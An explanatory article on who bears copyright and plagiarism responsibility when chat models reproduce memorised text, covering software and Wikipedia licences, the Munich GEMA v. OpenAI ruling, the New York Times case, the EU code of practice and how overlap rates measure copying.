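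Preventing copying is not always desirable, because some texts need to be exact. Programmers who use the GNU General Public License, for example, are supposed to include its exact text. A model that had seen the licence only once might remember roughly what it says and invent some of the wording, which is worse for the programmer than a perfect copy. Repeated copies in the training data also help a model learn which command is standard and which wording of a quotation is correct. A developer could keep more copies of licences, commands and famous quotations than of ordinary articles, but somebody would have to decide which texts belong in each group. For texts that must be exact, a chat service could instead fetch a reliable copy and link to it, rather than rely on what the model has memorised.

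## Who answers for copied text that the user did not ask for?

Even with filters and careful training, some people will publish copied passages believing the text is new. In copyright law, their ignorance usually affects how much they owe more than whether they infringed. The ordinary wording of their request matters more for the company behind the chat model, because it weakens its argument that the user caused the copying.

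### The user's position

Suppose that in 2024 a blogger had asked Claude 3 Opus for an article about black holes and published the reply, including the eight sentences from Wikipedia. Readers might accuse the blogger of plagiarism, which means presenting someone else's words as one's own. Universities, newspapers and professional bodies have rules against it, and some treat accidental copying more leniently. Plagiarism is not in itself illegal, and it can involve text that nobody owns, such as a paragraph from a nineteenth-century encyclopedia.

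The blogger would also have broken the terms of a licence. Wikipedia's contributors keep the copyright in what they write and let anyone reuse it under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA 4.0. People who reuse a passage must credit the source, link to the licence and indicate any changes. If they adapt the text, they must release the new version under the same terms. The licence ends automatically for anyone who breaks these conditions, but it resumes if they correct the problem within 30 days of discovering it, so people who copy unknowingly still have time to correct it.

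Software licences also impose conditions. The MIT licence requires anyone who copies a substantial part of the code to keep the copyright notice and the licence text. The GNU General Public License generally requires anyone who distributes a program containing code under this licence to offer the source code of the whole program on the same terms. A company that pastes code from a chat model's tutorial into its product could take on that obligation without knowing it.

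Someone who copies protected text without a valid licence, and without a legal exception such as quotation or fair use, infringes copyright. Not knowing about the infringement is generally no defence, but it can reduce the damages. In the United States, a court can lower the statutory damages for a work to $200 if the infringer had no reason to suspect infringement. A German court can forbid further publication even if the publisher was not at fault, but it awards damages only if the publisher acted intentionally or negligently.

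Contracts can shift the cost of a copyright claim to the provider. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend paying business customers against such claims over its Copilots' output if they had used the built-in filters. Users of free chat services can't normally count on such a promise.

None of this applies to wording that copyright doesn't protect. Anyone may reuse facts, names, commands and standard phrases that can hardly be worded another way. The import lines at the top of a program are almost certainly unprotected too. Claude 3 Haiku's Nginx configuration file is a harder case, because somebody chose which settings to include and wrote notes explaining them.

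### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

A German court has considered in detail who is responsible for copied text in a chatbot's reply. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court (Landgericht München I) ruled mostly in GEMA's favour.

According to LG München I's judgment *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for each song's lyrics by title, then for the chorus or a particular verse. They used GPT-4 and custom assistants based on GPT-4o, and no web search took place. The replies contained most of some songs and shorter passages from others, often mixed with invented lines.

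The court called these prompts very simple, but the custom assistants also had standing instructions that few people looking up a chorus would write. These described the assistants as experts who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and completely.

OpenAI argued that users were responsible because the replies arose only from their prompts, according to the court's press release in PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025). To show that users can provoke an output, OpenAI submitted a riddle with 13 small tasks, such as finding another word for "without breath" and multiplying six by six. The combined answers formed lines from two of the songs.

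LG München I held OpenAI directly responsible for the copied lyrics. OpenAI had chosen the training data and had designed and trained the models, which determined what the replies contained. GEMA's questions had supplied none of the lyrics, and the court found that merely typing a prompt did not make the user the copier. It accepted, however, that a user who provokes an output might become responsible for it.

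GEMA's prompts asked for existing text, unlike most of the prompts in the 2024 test by Aerni and colleagues. The court's reasoning should apply at least as strongly to a request for an encyclopedia article, which specifies even less of the wording, but the ruling doesn't decide that case. It also doesn't protect a user who publishes the reply, because publishing is a separate act that the user controls.

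GEMA also had less to prove than most claimants would. Copyright doesn't stop two people from independently writing the same sentence, so a claimant must show copying. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in its training data, and the court considered them too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. A claimant with a single matching sentence from the web might have to prove both that the sentence was in the training data and that the match was not a coincidence.

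Some of the passages were short, however. One was four lines from Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", with 15 words and a little over 100 characters. The court found these lines original enough for copyright protection, citing their repeated opening word, their rhythm and the contrast between outward strength and inner fragility. GitHub's filter would have ignored this match because it is under 150 characters. By contrast, a 15-word definition of a black hole might have no protection, because the facts leave the writer little choice of wording.

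The judgment is not final. Law professor Förster (2026) noted in April that an appeal was pending. The *GEMA v. OpenAI* page in law firm Hogan Lovells' case tracker lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

The Court of Justice of the European Union may answer part of the question in another case, Like Company v Google. According to IP STARS, a guide to intellectual property firms, one question before the court is whether a chatbot's provider reproduces a press article if the user's instruction matches or refers to the article and the reply displays some of it. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, reports that the court's Advocate General gave an opinion on 3 November 2026 that chatbots may infringe publishers' rights when they reuse press articles in real time. The opinion does not bind the judges and concerns fetched pages, so it may not resolve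 the question for memorised text.

### Does the model itself contain a copy?

LG München I also held that OpenAI's models contained unlawful copies of the lyrics. German law counts a work as copied when someone fixes it in a physical form from which people can perceive it, even if they need a device. The court found that the weights met this test and compared them to an MP3 file, which stores a song in compressed form. GEMA did not have to show where in the weights the lyrics were. An EU exception for text and data mining lets developers copy works while they assemble training data, but the court ruled that it does not cover copies that remain in the finished model.

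On 31 July 2026, the same court ordered the music generator company Suno to stop copying songs for training (LG München I, 2026). The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court again treated the model as containing copies, because people could get the originals out of it. The English High Court had reached the opposite result in November 2025, when it held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs.

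According to Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, no US court has yet decided whether a model contains a copy of the text it can reproduce. If it does, they explain, the developer may infringe copyright by creating the model, and so may anyone who downloads the weights, even if no user ever receives the text. Fair use could still excuse them. If the model merely has information from which it could assemble the text, only the output is likely to infringe.

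Lemley and Cooper think US courts applying current law will most likely find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is "straightforward to extract". They consider this result unsatisfying and suggest changes to the law. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the cases they discuss, though he had no clients as of July 2026.) The US Copyright Office took a broader view in a 2025 report. As Lemley and Cooper describe it, the Office holds that weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything contained in them is a fixed copy. They object that the Office cited no cases for this view.

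Ordinary requests matter most under Lemley and Cooper's test. Asking for an encyclopedia article and receiving it is perhaps the most straightforward way to extract a passage. A passage that appears only after thousands of attempts with a specially chosen opening would be a much weaker case. Under the Copyright Office's or the Munich court's view, such a passage could still count as a copy, because ease of retrieval is not decisive.

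### Normal use in the New York Times case

In January 2024, OpenAI said publicly that the Times's prompts were not typical use. The next month, it told the court that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products, and that this person had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the copied articles. The Times replied that it had only prompted the models with the openings of its own articles.

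In 2025 the US court refused to dismiss the claim that the models' outputs were substantially similar to the publishers' work, as Lemley and Cooper note. It also allowed a claim of contributory infringement to proceed, under which OpenAI and Microsoft are liable for knowingly helping users to infringe. That claim depends on the users themselves having infringed. The court did not decide in either ruling whether the prompts resembled normal use, because a judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true. The Munich court treated OpenAI, not its users, as the direct infringer.

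The court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs, so both sides can now draw on records of real conversations. OpenAI's count of verbatim outputs amounts to about one in 830,000 chats, and Microsoft's count of 16-word matches to about one in 138. The difference may reflect what each company counted more than how the products behave. A 16-word match can be a quotation from an official, and Copilot may have copied some of the text from pages it had just fetched.

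OpenAI cited its figure in October 2026, when it opposed the publishers' motion for summary judgment, a request for the judge to decide without a trial. The logs are better evidence of normal use than the Times's prompts. But they can't settle the whole case, because a publisher can have a valid claim over even one infringing copy, however many other chats contain none.

The reference publishers Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster, its subsidiary, also sued the AI search company Perplexity in September 2025 and OpenAI in March 2026. The suit against OpenAI is closer to the subject of the 2024 test, because Perplexity's answers rely heavily on pages it fetches from the web.

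### What the EU code asks of providers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training content in an infringing way. They also agree to prohibit infringing uses in their terms of service.

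Only the technical safeguards help someone who makes an ordinary request. A ban in the terms of service can discourage a person who sets out to copy a novel, but a blogger who believes the text is new has no reason to think the ban applies. The code doesn't set a maximum rate of copying or a minimum match length, so a provider could comply by filtering output, changing the training or both. It also covers only infringing output, not plagiarism of text that is free to copy.

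### What an overlap rate can prove

The 2024 overlap rates are good evidence against the claim that models copy only when someone manipulates them, but they can't show that a company infringed a particular person's copyright. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, similarly object to average extraction rates, which can badly misrepresent individual books. They gave models the openings of passages from 50 books and calculated the probability of an exact continuation. Passages that Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50 per cent chance of reproducing covered 43 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel. For *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta, the figure was 0.12 per cent.

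The overlap rate also measures something different from what a court considers. If the four lines from "Männer" appeared in a 2,000-character reply with no other matches, the overlap rate would be about 5 per cent. The Munich court found infringement even though invented lyrics surrounded the real ones. A tutorial with an overlap rate of 40 per cent might not infringe at all if all the matches were standard commands. Exact matching could also miss the chorus of "Es schneit", which the court recognised even though the punctuation was different in one of the Munich outputs.

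A low rate of copying doesn't clear a provider of responsibility. Suppose a company sends its model 1,000 ordinary requests and finds no copy of a publisher's text. If the requests are independent, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, because a model with that rate would produce no copies in about one such test in 20. At a million similar requests a day, that rate would mean 3,000 copies a day.

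Cooper and colleagues argue, following Cooper and Grimmelmann, that a useful claim should specify the type of prompt, the memorised text it produces and the probability of getting that text. For the black hole article, a Wikipedia contributor would need the reply, and the page's edit history to show which sentences they had written. Sending the same request several hundred times would show how often an ordinary user receives those sentences.
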